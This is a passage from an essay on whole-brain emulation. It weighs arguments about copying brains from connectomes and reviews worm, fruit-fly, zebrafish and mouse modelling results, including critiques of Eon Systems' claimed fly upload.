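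Another of his examples challenges the hope that a brain contains a few kinds of parts arranged in many ways. The thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, contains junctions where three neurons meet instead of two, and one of the three sends signals out through its dendrites. If there are many such oddities, the list of parts may be as long as the list of circuits, and cataloguing parts would save no work. Byrnes argues that the list of circuits can have at most hundreds or perhaps a few thousand entries, because people have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which also have to build the rest of the body. The argument is good, but it also limits the list of parts, because the same genes specify them. A 2023 atlas of the mouse brain groups cells into more than 5,000 clusters, though many of these may follow nearly the same rules.

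He also points out that neurons can store lasting information by changing which genes are active, and that glial cells in the brain's daily clock change their gene activity over hours. One large family of receptors starts chains of chemical reactions that can alter almost anything about a cell, at almost any speed. His last example is that modellers have not reproduced everything the worm *C. elegans* does with its 302 neurons.

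Byrnes may have chosen unusually difficult cells, several of them from regions that regulate the body rather than carry out abstract reasoning, and the cortex may be more uniform. But the taste neurons are in the cortex, and the rest of the cortex depends on those other regions for arousal and motivation.

### Errors that don't cancel

When The New Atlantis criticised a 2009 claim that researchers had simulated a cat's brain, a physicist replied in the comments that neurons are too noisy for exact biological accuracy to matter. The critic answered that the brain may filter out small errors, but nobody knows which details are only noise or can safely be left out.

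Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 equally strong inputs, and a copyist gets the strength of each one wrong by about 10%. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is wrong by only about 0.1%. But if the copyist leaves out a chemical that weakens all these synapses by 10%, every input is about 11% too strong, and so is the total. After passing through ten stages that each make it 11% too strong, a signal is nearly three times as strong as it should be.

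Errors from missing knowledge would usually be systematic in this way. A modeller who has the wrong rule for one type of cell repeats the mistake in every cell of that type. Living brains have some protection against steady errors, because a neuron that fires too much for a day or two becomes harder to excite. But this protection is one of the slow processes that copyists know least about, and a frozen emulation wouldn't have it.

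Repairing a faulty copy would be harder than noticing the fault. If an emulated physicist can't concentrate, the scan may have missed a molecule, the model of some cell may have the wrong form, or the model may have the right form but be too imprecise. Byrnes argues that until the simulation of a part of the brain matches its behaviour, the makers have "a bad model and no clue how to fix it". Even when it starts to match, they can't tell whether the match is close enough, because they don't know what that part of the brain is supposed to do.

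Someone who knew what a part of the brain does could often find a substitute that takes less computation. For example, glial cells help the brain keep track of the time of day, and an engineer who knows this might replace them with a software clock. Without that knowledge, the engineer has to simulate the cells' changing gene activity or leave it out. Leaving it out could disrupt the copied physicist's sleep, and the engineer wouldn't know why.

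### Learning, from milliseconds to weeks

The brain's learning rules are the hardest part to copy without understanding, because they operate at several speeds at once.

| Timescale | What changes | What a copy would lack without it |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages, and so which neurons fire | Any thought at all |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | Synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with use | Normal rhythms, and probably part of the ability to hold an idea in mind |
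| Minutes to hours | Synapses strengthen or weaken more durably | A memory of this morning's conversation |
| Hours to days | Neurons make new proteins and adjust how easily they fire | Lasting memories and stable activity |
| Days to weeks | Synapses appear and disappear | Much of the gradual growth of expertise |

Neuroscientists understand the fastest changes best. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the spike in a squid's nerve fibre, and modellers still use versions of them. A later model by Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram describes the next fastest changes well. In their model, each spike uses up part of a synapse's supply of neurotransmitter, and the supply recovers over about a second.

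The rules for how synapses change over minutes depend on circumstances. In an experiment on cultured neurons, a synapse grew stronger if the receiving cell repeatedly fired a few milliseconds after the sending cell, and weaker if the receiving cell fired just before. In other experiments, the result also depended on how fast the cells fired, where the synapse sat on the dendrite, and which neuromodulators were present. Nobody knows whether these rules hold for the irregular activity of a working brain.

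Over hours and days, learning involves the cell's genes and protein-making machinery. Animals given a drug that blocks protein production can often learn a task and remember it for about an hour, but they forget it by the next day. Over weeks, the wiring changes too, so a map of the connectome begins to go out of date.

Slow rules are also harder to measure. The methods that show a synapse in full detail destroy the tissue, so they can't show the same synapse before and after a week of learning. Microscopes can follow some synapses in a living animal for weeks, but only near the brain's surface, and they reveal little of the chemistry. Researchers can grow neurons in a dish and destroy them at different stages, but each neuron can be examined in full detail at only one moment. Slow events are scarcer too. A year of continuous recording covers more than 31 million seconds but only 365 nights,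 so it gives a modeller far less evidence about what happens overnight than about what happens when someone hears a word.

Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models partly by whether they can learn over seconds, days or years. A copy of a physicist would need all three kinds of learning. Henry Molaison lost most of the slower kinds in 1953, when brain surgery left him largely unable to form new memories. He could still hold a conversation, and he scored above average on an intelligence test, but he forgot people soon after they left the room and could never have followed a research problem from one week to the next.

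### How small a change alters a mind

Drugs show how sensitive these slow processes are. A patient who takes a benzodiazepine before a medical procedure may answer questions sensibly throughout and remember none of it afterwards. The drug strengthens the effect of one neurotransmitter at one family of receptors without changing the wiring. Common antidepressants raise serotonin levels within hours, but patients usually wait weeks for their mood to improve, presumably because the brain slowly adjusts to the change. A model of only the fast effects would miss this improvement. Losing a night's sleep also makes it harder to form new memories, and animal experiments suggest this is partly because it disrupts protein production.

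The genetic evidence is more mixed. A common variant of the gene COMT changes one amino acid in an enzyme that breaks down dopamine. Early studies linked it to differences in memory and flexible thinking, but when Jennifer Barnett and colleagues pooled the research in 2008, they found little effect on most tests. Rare mutations can do far more damage. A fault in one copy of a sodium channel gene can cause Dravet syndrome, a severe childhood epilepsy that usually impairs intellectual development.

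A copy may not need to be perfect. Human brains work with billions of different combinations of genes, and many people function well on too much caffeine and too little sleep. Some patients who lose much of their brain tissue can still talk and reason. A copy with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble a person on long-term medication, still recognisably herself but with a changed memory, temper or drive. It might also drift into a state that no living brain reaches, and doctors would have no experience from which to predict what happens next.

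A project to copy exceptional people has less room for error than one that could copy anyone. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and the physicist is four standard deviations above the average, a level that about one person in 32,000 reaches. If her copy loses one standard deviation, about one person in 740 is at least as able as the copy. That is roughly 11 million living people, and employers could hire one of them instead. A copy of an average person that lost the same amount could still do many ordinary jobs.

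Original research may also need several abilities at once. In 1957, the physicist William Shockley suggested that a scientist's output depends on the product of about eight factors, such as finding a good problem, recognising a result and persisting until it is published. If a copying error reduced each factor by 10%, output would fall by 57%. This is only a model, but copying errors would plausibly do more harm to work that requires several demanding steps than to work that requires one.

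The mathematician Paul Erdős took amphetamines for many years. According to a well-known anecdote, his friend Ronald Graham bet him $500 in 1979 that he couldn't give them up for a month. Erdős won, but complained that he had stared at blank paper without any ideas and that mathematics had lost a month. He may have been suffering from withdrawal, and one man's complaint proves little. But if he was right, without the drug he was still sane, sociable and recognisably Erdős, yet lacked the ability that would have made him worth copying.

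### Scanning the molecules and training a translator

Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, offer the strongest reply to both criticisms. They agree that wiring is not enough, and propose scanning molecules as well. They also agree that nobody can work out every cell's settings by hand, and propose training a machine-learning system to do it. They call this system a compiler because it would translate detailed images of brain tissue into numbers a simulator can use.

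As in davidad's plan, the system would learn from tissue that researchers had recorded alive and then scanned. The recordings would show how individual synapses and stretches of dendrite respond to stimulation with light, drugs or electricity. The system could then estimate the responses of tissue that nobody had recorded, and the uncertainty of each estimate. Researchers wouldn't have to record every circuit in a brain, but they would have to cover hundreds of classes of synapse and cell, each under several conditions.

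This addresses much of Mandelbaum's argument. A photograph of dead tissue can't show how much dopamine was present when the person was thinking, but it can show which dopamine receptors each neuron had. If the training data include tissue with different amounts of dopamine, the system can learn how a neuron with those receptors would respond to each amount. There is already some evidence that structure reveals function. In some kinds of synapse, size and cell type predict a substantial share of the differences in strength, and software can identify a fly synapse's neurotransmitter from an electron microscope image.

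The training data don't exist yet, so modellers have to guess. *Relating synaptic connectivity to function based on a full contactome* (Waitzmann, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) notes that even for fully mapped circuits, many models use physiological settings that no measurement constrains.

Kording and colleagues describe several things that could go wrong. Counting receptors may not show how well they work, since that depends on how the cell assembles and anchors them. Some chemical information may be lost at death. A system trained on one species, brain region or state of health may fail on another. Small errors might build up across a simulated brain. Artificial neural networks still work when engineers round off their numbers, but nobody knows whether brains would. The researchers also worry that a model nobody understands would be hard to repair. Their examples of what it might be missing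 include gene activity, the daily rhythms of glial cells, and learning that depends on the past few hours, all of which Byrnes mentions too.

They propose testing the system first on the retina, where scientists can control the light that goes in and record the spikes that come out. They say the programme fails if the system fails even there. This is a better test than matching a recording the modellers have already seen, because the system would have to predict the effects of drugs and other interventions that were not in its training data.

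### Skipping the biology

A bolder proposal leaves out the receptors. In a comment on Byrnes's post, a participant in a workshop on emulation suggested filling a mouse's surroundings with cameras and sensors, and training an artificial neural network to control a simulated mouse until it behaved just like the real one. A second network would then learn to predict the first one's settings from a brain scan. Gwern Branwen's essay *WBE and DRL* similarly suggests that an AI network could learn from brain data, as a compromise between starting from scratch and copying every neuron.

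These methods avoid cataloguing thousands of molecules, but they risk producing what Zanichelli and colleagues call a simulation, which matches behaviour without reproducing its causes. The mouse project might fully reproduce ordinary mouse behaviour, because mice do much the same things every day and researchers can film as many as they like. An exceptional physicist would be harder to copy this way, because the copy would need to produce ideas she hasn't had yet, and researchers could film only one person.

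### Would understanding be any faster?

Defenders of copying can use several of Byrnes's examples against him. If decades of work on thirty lobster neurons haven't explained their rhythms, explaining 86 billion human neurons could take far longer than copying them. Byrnes also mentions a dispute about how cells in the retina detect movement, which has lasted more than fifty years. A connectome of a fly's motion-detecting circuit, published in 2017, showed which synapses excite and which inhibit, but it didn't settle the dispute. If scientists can't agree on how such a simple ability works, waiting for them to explain scientific creativity doesn't seem faster than copying a brain.

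Knowledge of the brain's parts may also be easier to transfer from mice to people. A rule for a type of mouse synapse might need only small corrections to apply to people, and researchers can check it on human tissue that surgeons remove during operations. Knowing how a mouse recognises its rivals would help researchers much less in explaining how a person chooses a research problem, and they can't ethically do many of the experiments on people that this would require.

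Byrnes says he finds questions about what circuits are for more tractable than most people do, but admits he may be deluded. His milk example is persuasive because anyone can see what the hormone does, but nobody can write such a one-line rule for most of the cortex. He could answer that engineers need to explain only the learning algorithms, which the genome limits to a manageable number, and could copy everything the person learned without explaining it. That would be a much smaller task than explaining a whole mind, but it would also teach people how to build an artificial mind without copying anyone, and they might do that before anyone is copied.

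A project would probably combine the two methods. Engineers could simulate the fast electrical activity from measured parts, then study the circuits where the copy failed until they could supply what was missing. This would require less understanding than Byrnes asks for, but it would still require the most understanding of the processes that change a mind over days and weeks, which scientists understand least.

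### Would the copy grow into the same person?

Researchers will be tempted to let machine learning fill those gaps with whatever rules fit the data. Suppose there are two candidate rules for how a synapse strengthens when two neurons fire together. Under the first, the change lasts, while under the second it fades by the next day unless dopamine arrives within an hour. Both rules fit a thirty-minute experiment equally well. But if each rule runs in a copy of the physicist while she reads for a month, the copies will become different scientists, because one will remember gossip as firmly as discoveries and the other will remember mostly what excited her.

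Real models have thousands of such choices, and the lobster simulations suggest that many wrong combinations can pass a test. Marder's group also removed stomach circuits from crabs and warmed the circuits in a dish. All of them kept a normal rhythm at temperatures the crabs usually encounter, but they broke down in different ways at higher temperatures. Circuits that behave alike in familiar conditions can behave differently in unfamiliar ones, and new research problems are unfamiliar almost by definition.

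Training on performance makes this worse. It is easier to find a learning rule that makes a copy good at physics than to find the rule that this physicist's brain used. The result might behave like her for a minute, but learn in some inhuman way and gradually stop resembling her. This may not matter to someone who only wants a capable machine, and the foreign rule might even be an improvement. But each gap that engineers fill this way weakens the argument for copying an exceptional person and makes the result more like an ordinary AI system that started from a brain scan.

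Tests like those that Kording and colleagues propose could catch many of these mistakes in a model of a synapse or a retina, because experimenters can compare the model's predictions with recordings of real tissue. They can't make that comparison for a physicist's judgment over the year after her scan, because the scan will have destroyed her brain.

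## What attempts to copy small brains have shown

Experiments on worms, flies, fish and mice are the most direct test of premise 1, the claim that engineers can copy a brain from component-level understanding, because researchers can check the copy against any number of living animals. They can't check a copied physicist against the physicist she would have become. With a fly, they can switch on one neuron using a flash of light, switch on the same neuron in the model, and see whether the two react alike.

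A model that behaves like its animal is evidence for copying only if the parts copied from the animal produced that behaviour. Every model combines measurements of the animal with the modellers' assumptions, and many also contain settings that a computer adjusted until the behaviour looked right.

### The worm's missing signals

*C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published a map of their connections in 1986. Researchers have now mapped about ten worms, but no program reproduces everything the animal does. Schons admits in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that critics use this to challenge the whole field, asking how anyone can hope to emulate something bigger.

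Like other connectomes, the worm's omits the strength of the connections and often doesn't show whether one neuron excites or inhibits the next. Most worm neurons also signal through gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, so standard models of spiking neurons don't fit them.

In 2023, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and two colleagues measured how well the wiring predicts the signals. They used light to activate one neuron at a time in living worms, and recorded calcium levels, which rise when a neuron is active, in the surrounding neurons. Across more than 23,000 pairs of neurons, the results often differed from predictions based on the wiring. Some neurons responded to cells they weren't directly connected to. Many of these responses disappeared in mutant worms that couldn't release neuropeptides normally, so some of the signals must travel through the fluid between cells. The measured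 responses also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did.

Some of the neuropeptide signals took effect in less than a second. This counts against davidad's argument that a copy can ignore most diffusing chemicals because they are too slow to affect quick reactions. But chemicals don't have far to travel in a worm's tiny head, so they may not act as quickly in a human brain.

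Modellers have added muscles and surroundings to the worm's wiring. OpenWorm, a 2010s project, combined the connections with models of ion channels and the body. BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers published in 2024, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in detail and has them control a soft body in simulated fluid. Its makers took the connections and neuron shapes from real worms, then trained the connection strengths until the neurons' activity rose and fell together as it does in recordings. The model worm crawls towards food in a zigzag, much as a real one does. But its connections stay fixed while it runs, so it can't learn, whereas a real worm can learn to associate a smell with an experience. Schons calls the behaviour of both models "limited and often inaccurate", though he thinks they are remarkable given their budgets.

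The worm may be an unusually hard case. A commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critical essay from March 2026, argued that each neuron in a tiny nervous system is a specialist, so a model has to get every one right. In larger brains, the commenter suggested, neurons become more interchangeable and more of the behaviour depends on the connections. Another commenter replied that a large brain can be very sensitive to a small change that affects all its cells at once, and gave LSD as an example. By a rough estimate, about ten molecules per synapse are enough to transform a person's state of mind. The first commenter answered that LSD also changes small groups of neurons in a dish, where a modeller could catch the error early. The fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, which gave researchers a chance to test these views.

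### A fly brain made of identical neurons

In October 2024, the FlyWire Consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley built a computer simulation of most of it. They copied the connections between neurons and the number of synapses in each connection. To determine whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, they used software that predicts from microscope images which neurotransmitter it releases. They made the neurons identical in every other respect.

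Each simulated neuron rests at −52 millivolts. When a neighbour fires, the neuron's voltage rises or falls in proportion to the number of synapses between them, then drifts back within a few hundredths of a second. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, resets and affects its own neighbours 1.8 milliseconds later. At the published settings, a resting neuron fires only if a spike arrives through roughly 160 excitatory synapses at once.

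*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes the strength of a single synapse as the model's one free parameter. Shiu's team set it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons would activate MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube), so this response wasn't a prediction. Changing the strength by 30% made little difference. The model did predict which neurons in between would respond to sugar or water, which would make a fly extend its proboscis if activated, and which would take part in cleaning the antennae. The team tested many of these predictions by activating or silencing the same neurons in living flies.

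About nine in ten of the predictions were right, but most neurons don't make a fly extend its proboscis, so a model that predicted "no effect" every time would also score well. The correct predictions that a neuron would have an effect are more impressive. When the team shuffled the connections, sugar almost never made MN9 fire, so the result depended on the real wiring, not just on the network's size.

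This is the best evidence so far for premise 1. The modellers used the same crude rule for every neuron and ignored the cells' shapes and nearly all their chemistry, yet they still learned things about living flies that nobody had programmed into the model.

### Training the missing settings

Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues used a different method to fill in the details missing from the map. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, copying the connections among 64 cell types and repeating the pattern across the eye. The strengths of the connections and the properties of each cell type were unknown, so the team had a computer adjust them until the network could judge movement in video clips.

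The team never trained the network on recordings of neural activity, but the network still predicted how individual cell types respond to light and movement, including which types respond most strongly to movement in a particular direction. Its predictions agreed with 26 earlier studies.

The method worked because everyone knew what the circuit was for. Using it on a human brain would require naming the task that each circuit performs, which is easy for motion vision and very hard for most of the cortex. The resulting model also represents a typical fly's visual system rather than any one fly's. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, points out in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the modellers averaged many examples of the circuit into a template.

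### The "uploaded" fly of March 2026

Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, is a San Francisco company that wants to emulate human brains. In early March 2026, its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean itself and then eats, while dots flicker beside it in the shape of a brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported his claim that this was the first time a complete brain emulation had produced several behaviours in a body. Andregg (2026), the company's chief executive, went further in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, calling the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy".

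Two days later, Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), explained how the company had joined several published models. The brain model is Shiu's. The body is NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints that other researchers built from an X-ray scan. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. Eon's program then reads a handful of neurons that carry commands out of the brain, and uses their activity to start or steer prebuilt programs that move the body. For example, a neuron called oDN1 sets the walking speed, and DNa01 and DNa02 control turning. The flickering dots come mostly from Lappalainen's visual model, whose influence on the fly's behaviour Eon calls "somewhat decorative".

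The connectome therefore helps choose when the fly walks, turns, grooms or eats, but it doesn't move the legs. In a real fly, some 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord (the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord) do that, and the model had none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if a script with three rules replaced the brain: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise, walk forward.

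The Carboncopies Foundation made the same criticism, adding that a body with built-in balance and a fixed gait can turn almost any signal into plausible steps. It wanted tests of the model's internal activity, such as whether the model has the fly's internal compass, and of whether it carries the memories of the fly whose brain was scanned.

Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington had already begun work on *The digital sphinx* when Eon's video came out, and they then hurried to publish it. They connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained another network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the result walked like a fly. A convincing gait is therefore no evidence that the right brain is controlling the body, at least when something between the two has been trained to produce that gait.

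Whether the sphinx's criticism applies to Eon's fly depends on how Eon built the fly, and accounts differ. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that Eon had connected the brain and body using deep reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for good results. Eon says that it used walking controllers trained to imitate flies, and chose the links between brain and body by hand. If so, the fly's weakness differs slightly from the sphinx's, but the conclusion is the same, because the controllers could produce walking before anyone connected a brain to them. Turaga told The Transmitter that a random network might work as well, and that nobody could rule this out until Eon published the details.

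Shiu largely agreed. He said the fly was not a full copy and that he would rather call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Eon's technical account also says the results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's whole range of behaviour, and that learning, hunger and other internal states are largely missing. The account doesn't explain the 91% figure, which resembles the success rate of predictions from Shiu's earlier brain model, which had no body. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, which reprints Wissner-Gross's announcement, gives 95% for that earlier model.

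Andregg defended his wording by telling The Verge that uploading comes in degrees. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* replies that, by that standard, Shiu's model would already have been a partial upload in 2024, before Eon added a body, and any model with some real anatomy would count as one too.

### Fifteen tests of a brain with its nerve cord

Newer maps include the nerve cord. One, BANC, is of a female fly, and another, MaleCNS, is of a male. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes the female's nervous system as a set of local circuits that coordinate with one another, with less central control than many scientists had assumed.

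Minnick and colleagues ran the female's map with Shiu's neuron model without changing the model's settings. Before running anything, they wrote down 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew, and what would count as success for each. A pathway passed only if the signal got through, matched the animal's behaviour, and disappeared when they shuffled the connections.

Seven tests passed. Sugar made the motor neuron MN9 fire, and bitter tastes suppressed that response. Neurons that detect an approaching object activated the giant fibre, which triggers a fly's escape jump. A command for cleaning the head reached the front legs. Four other tests worked only partly or only after the team added something, and four failed.

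A signal got through if the pathway supplied at least about 2% of its target's input synapses, and none got through at 0.03% or less. The giant fibre supplies only 0.5% of the chemical synapses on the motor neuron for jumping, because in a real fly the two cells also have an electrical connection. The map doesn't include that connection, so the signal failed at first. When the team added the connection by hand, the signal got through.

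The two passes for steering neurons are doubtful. In a living fly, one of these neurons turns the animal towards the side the neuron is on, partly by shortening the strides of the legs there. The silent model had no ongoing activity to reduce, so the neuron could only excite the legs, which would turn the simulated fly the wrong way. When the model had some background activity, the neuron began to suppress the legs on its own side, but slightly too weakly to pass the test.

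The model's errors with smell were more instructive. A fly recognises odours partly by which of its Kenyon cells fire. These cells belong to the mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning, and in a real fly an odour activates only 5–10% of them. In the model, every odour activated about 68%, and the activity continued after the odour had gone. The team traced this to a loop involving one class of neuron that, in real flies, excites its neighbours largely through electrical connections. The model treated these neurons' chemical synapses as full-strength excitation. Reducing the synapses' effect to 15% brought the Kenyon cells close to normal. The software had also labelled another cell as excitatory, although it inhibits the Kenyon cells in a real fly.

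Minnick and colleagues then added a learning rule, well known from experiments, by which dopamine weakens the synapses from Kenyon cells to the neurons that favour approach. Before training, all 20 simulated flies went to the source of an odour, and afterwards none did. But with the original settings, the flies also learned to avoid the odour when they got the dopamine signal without smelling anything, because their Kenyon cells were firing all the time. The flies learned the association properly only after the team corrected their sense of smell.

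Most connectome models have not gone this far towards learning. However, the team supplied both the rule and the dopamine signal, and also had to choose which output neurons counted for and against approach. When it added up the activity of all the output neurons instead, 19 of the 20 trained flies still went to the odour.

### Navigation by one number

The team tested navigation by putting the network in NeuroMechFly and running it in nine arenas with walls and a total of 32 odour sources. The fly reached 95% of the sources. With shuffled wiring it reached only 18%, even though each neuron kept the same number of connections. Minnick and colleagues concluded that the navigation came from the measured wiring.

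A month later, Muñoz Arias rebuilt the experiment in *The cyborg fly* (2026) and found what the wiring had contributed. In the original design, a hand-written rule turns the fly towards the side with more odour. How strongly the rule acts depends on one number from the network, the balance between neurons that favour approach and those that favour avoidance. Shuffling the wiring brought this number close to zero, which switched the rule off. When Muñoz Arias held the number constant, the shuffled fly navigated as well as the real one.

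| Odour sources reached, out of 32 | Minnick and colleagues | Muñoz Arias's rebuild | Rebuild with the number held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.3 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.8 | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body disabled | 3.5 | 2.7 | 24.8 |
| Random walk | 2.2 | 1.9 | – |

The rebuild didn't match the original score, and Muñoz Arias had to guess some details. But the last column is hard to explain if the connectome was doing the navigation. With the male's map, the shuffled network even scored higher than the real one. Minnick and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that the rule computes the turn and that they hadn't shown the connectome doing so. They still wrote in the abstract that navigation "needs the measured wiring", which is true only because their rule needed a number from that wiring.

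A shuffled control is the standard answer to the criticism that any network would have done as well. This case shows its limits, because the control tests only what passes from the network to the body, which here was a single number.

### Reflexes without walking

Muñoz Arias also ran the female's and the male's maps in simulated bodies and recorded what each did without help. Sugar on the mouthparts made the proboscis extend. When something pushed a leg joint, the motor neurons resisted, and this reflex persisted in 39 of 40 trials with different simulated muscles and motors. An approaching object triggered an escape signal in the male. Motor neuron spikes alone could make the wings beat.

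Neither fly could walk. The front legs usually stepped alternately, but the six legs never coordinated, and the fly tipped over. In flight, it tilted past 45 degrees within about a quarter of a second. Engineered controllers for walking and flying solved both problems, and the connectome could then steer the flies. For example, one neuron turned the flying body at about 400 degrees per second.

He suggests several reasons for the failure. Synapse counts are only a rough guide to how strong a connection is. The map leaves out neuromodulators, learning and most electrical connections. The simulated body may also be wrong, since it stopped rotating in the air much sooner than a real fly does. Nobody knows which of these matters most, so the failure doesn't rule out that a better scan would produce a fly that stays upright.

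The synapse counts are a particular worry because the male has only 7% more neurons than the female in these datasets but three times as many recorded synapses. Much of that gap probably comes from how the researchers detected synapses, so Muñoz Arias had to give each synapse in the male a lower strength. Results can also vary between models of the same animal. In his runs, MN9 fired about 91 times a second on the FlyWire map and roughly half as fast on the female map. With the same strong sugar input, it fired only 1.9 times a second in Minnick and colleagues' version of the same female.

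Other teams use training to make up for what the map lacks. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the fly's connectome as the layout of a neural network and trains the network to control the body. This may be a good way to build a walking robot, but it is hard to tell how much of the walking ability comes from the connectome rather than the training.

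### A fish and a cubic millimetre of mouse

The flies that provided the connectomes were dead before anyone could compare their brain activity with the models, so researchers have checked the models against other flies. With zebrafish larvae, they could check a model against the same animal that provided the connectome. The larvae have about 100,000 neurons and are transparent, so researchers can record activity in most of the brain under a microscope before slicing it to map its connections.

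ZAPBench, a benchmark released in 2025, contains recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in one larva as it responded to a series of tests. Contestants have to predict what the neurons will do next. Researchers are still reconstructing the same fish's wiring, and Schons expects the combination to be one of the most promising datasets for modellers. They will then be able to test whether a map of the fish's wiring improves predictions of its activity.

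The best-known model of a whole fish, simZFish, relies more on reverse engineering. Its makers built a circuit based on experiments on how larvae swim to keep their place in a current, and gave it simulated eyes, a body and water. The model predicted kinds of neural response that nobody had seen, and the team then found them in living fish. It also worked in a robot in a real river. For this single reflex, which scientists already understood well, reverse engineering has so far produced a more complete working model of an animal than copying has. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a better result for copying on a smaller scale: a model based on the wiring accurately predicted the activity that helps a larva hold its eyes still.

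Scientists have measured wiring and activity together in one small piece of mouse brain. The MICrONS project, which published its main results in 2025, recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos. The team then sliced and scanned the same cubic millimetre of tissue, about 0.2% of the mouse's brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons, and software detected 523 million synapses in it. People have corrected the software's tracing of only a small fraction of the neurons.

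The project's most successful model is a simulation rather than an emulation, because it doesn't copy this wiring. Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues trained a large neural network on recordings from several mice watching videos. With a little extra data from a new mouse, the network could predict how that mouse's neurons would respond, even to kinds of image it had never been trained on. Other members of the project used the model to help interpret the wiring. They worked out what each neuron responds to, and found that neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect.

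Researchers who model a brain from the bottom up have to invent much of the wiring. In 2020, Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated about 52,000 neurons of the mouse's visual cortex. They estimated the connections from many separate experiments and adjusted them until the simulated firing resembled recordings. In 2025, the institute and Japanese researchers ran a model of the whole mouse cortex, with nine million neurons, on the Fugaku supercomputer. The run showed that the computing was possible, but the model couldn't be a copy of any mouse's cortex because nobody has mapped a whole one synapse by synapse.

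### How much recording a map would need

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar of Columbia University studied the problem of missing settings mathematically. They gave one artificial network, the student, the same connections and connection strengths as another, the teacher. The student lacked the teacher's other settings, such as how easily each neuron becomes active. They then trained the student to reproduce the teacher's activity.

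A 2025 paper reported that a network's wiring often did little to determine what the network would do. "Student" networks with the same wiring as a "teacher" network could match it on the task they were trained on while their individual neurons behaved quite differently. Recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons removed most of this ambiguity, and the student could then predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons. A student without the teacher's wiring couldn't do this, however well it matched the recorded neurons.

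The number of neurons that must be recorded depends mainly on how many independent patterns their activity contains, and much less on how many neurons there are. If the activity of 100,000 neurons mostly rises and falls together in a few dozen patterns, recording a few hundred neurons might be enough.

This result is encouraging for emulation, since no one will soon record every neuron in a mammal's brain. But Beiran and Litwin-Kumar assumed that the student had the exact strength of every connection and the right kind of equation for every neuron. A real connectome provides neither, and the worm has signals that don't follow the wiring. The result also means that researchers would have to record the exceptional person's neurons while she was alive, across the full range of her thinking. Recordings of her looking at pictures may not determine the settings she uses for physics.

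Zanichelli and colleagues reach a similar view on practical grounds, describing today's models as severely short of data. A laptop can run a model of an insect's brain, according to Schons, but almost no datasets contain both the wiring and the activity of one animal. The best recordings cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a worm's neurons. They are usually made with the animal held still and at speeds too slow to catch single spikes. The researchers also want more experiments that switch neurons on and off, as Randi's team did, because watching activity alone often can't show which neuron affects which.

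The 2025 study scored existing models from 0 to 3 on ten scales, and none did well on all of them. Against the study's minimum requirements for an emulation, Shiu's model gets the timing of spikes roughly right but gives every cell the same properties. It includes about 127,000 of the fly's 139,255 neurons, or 91%, which meets the 90% threshold for a "whole brain" in the study's full text but misses the 95% threshold on its companion website. No model yet comes close to Schons's higher standard of a "biologically faithful" emulation, which must also be able to grow and prune connections, respond to several neuromodulators and control a body.

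Zanichelli and colleagues are nonetheless optimistic about small animals. They say that neuroscientists are now collecting enough data to emulate brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies and larval fish. Shiu, one of the five authors, owns shares in Eon, as the website discloses. Later results suggest that the forecast may be right about the wiring but too early about the rest. The fly models of late 2026 drew on two complete nervous systems but still lacked electrical connections, neuromodulators and any way of measuring a synapse's strength.

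### What is left of the porting analogy

The fly experiments show that Hanson's porting can work even with surprisingly crude rules for the parts. Minnick and colleagues wrote down beforehand that they expected bitter tastes not to suppress feeding in the model, because the most direct connections looked excitatory. The model suppressed feeding anyway, as a real fly does. Like the payroll program's forgotten overtime rule, this behaviour appeared in the copy although nobody had deliberately put it there.

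The worm is weaker evidence against the analogy than critics suppose, because its neurons depend heavily on signals outside the wiring. The fly's brain is much bigger, yet it has turned out to be easier to predict in some respects. If this pattern holds, a mouse might be easier still per neuron, but two species are too few to establish a trend.

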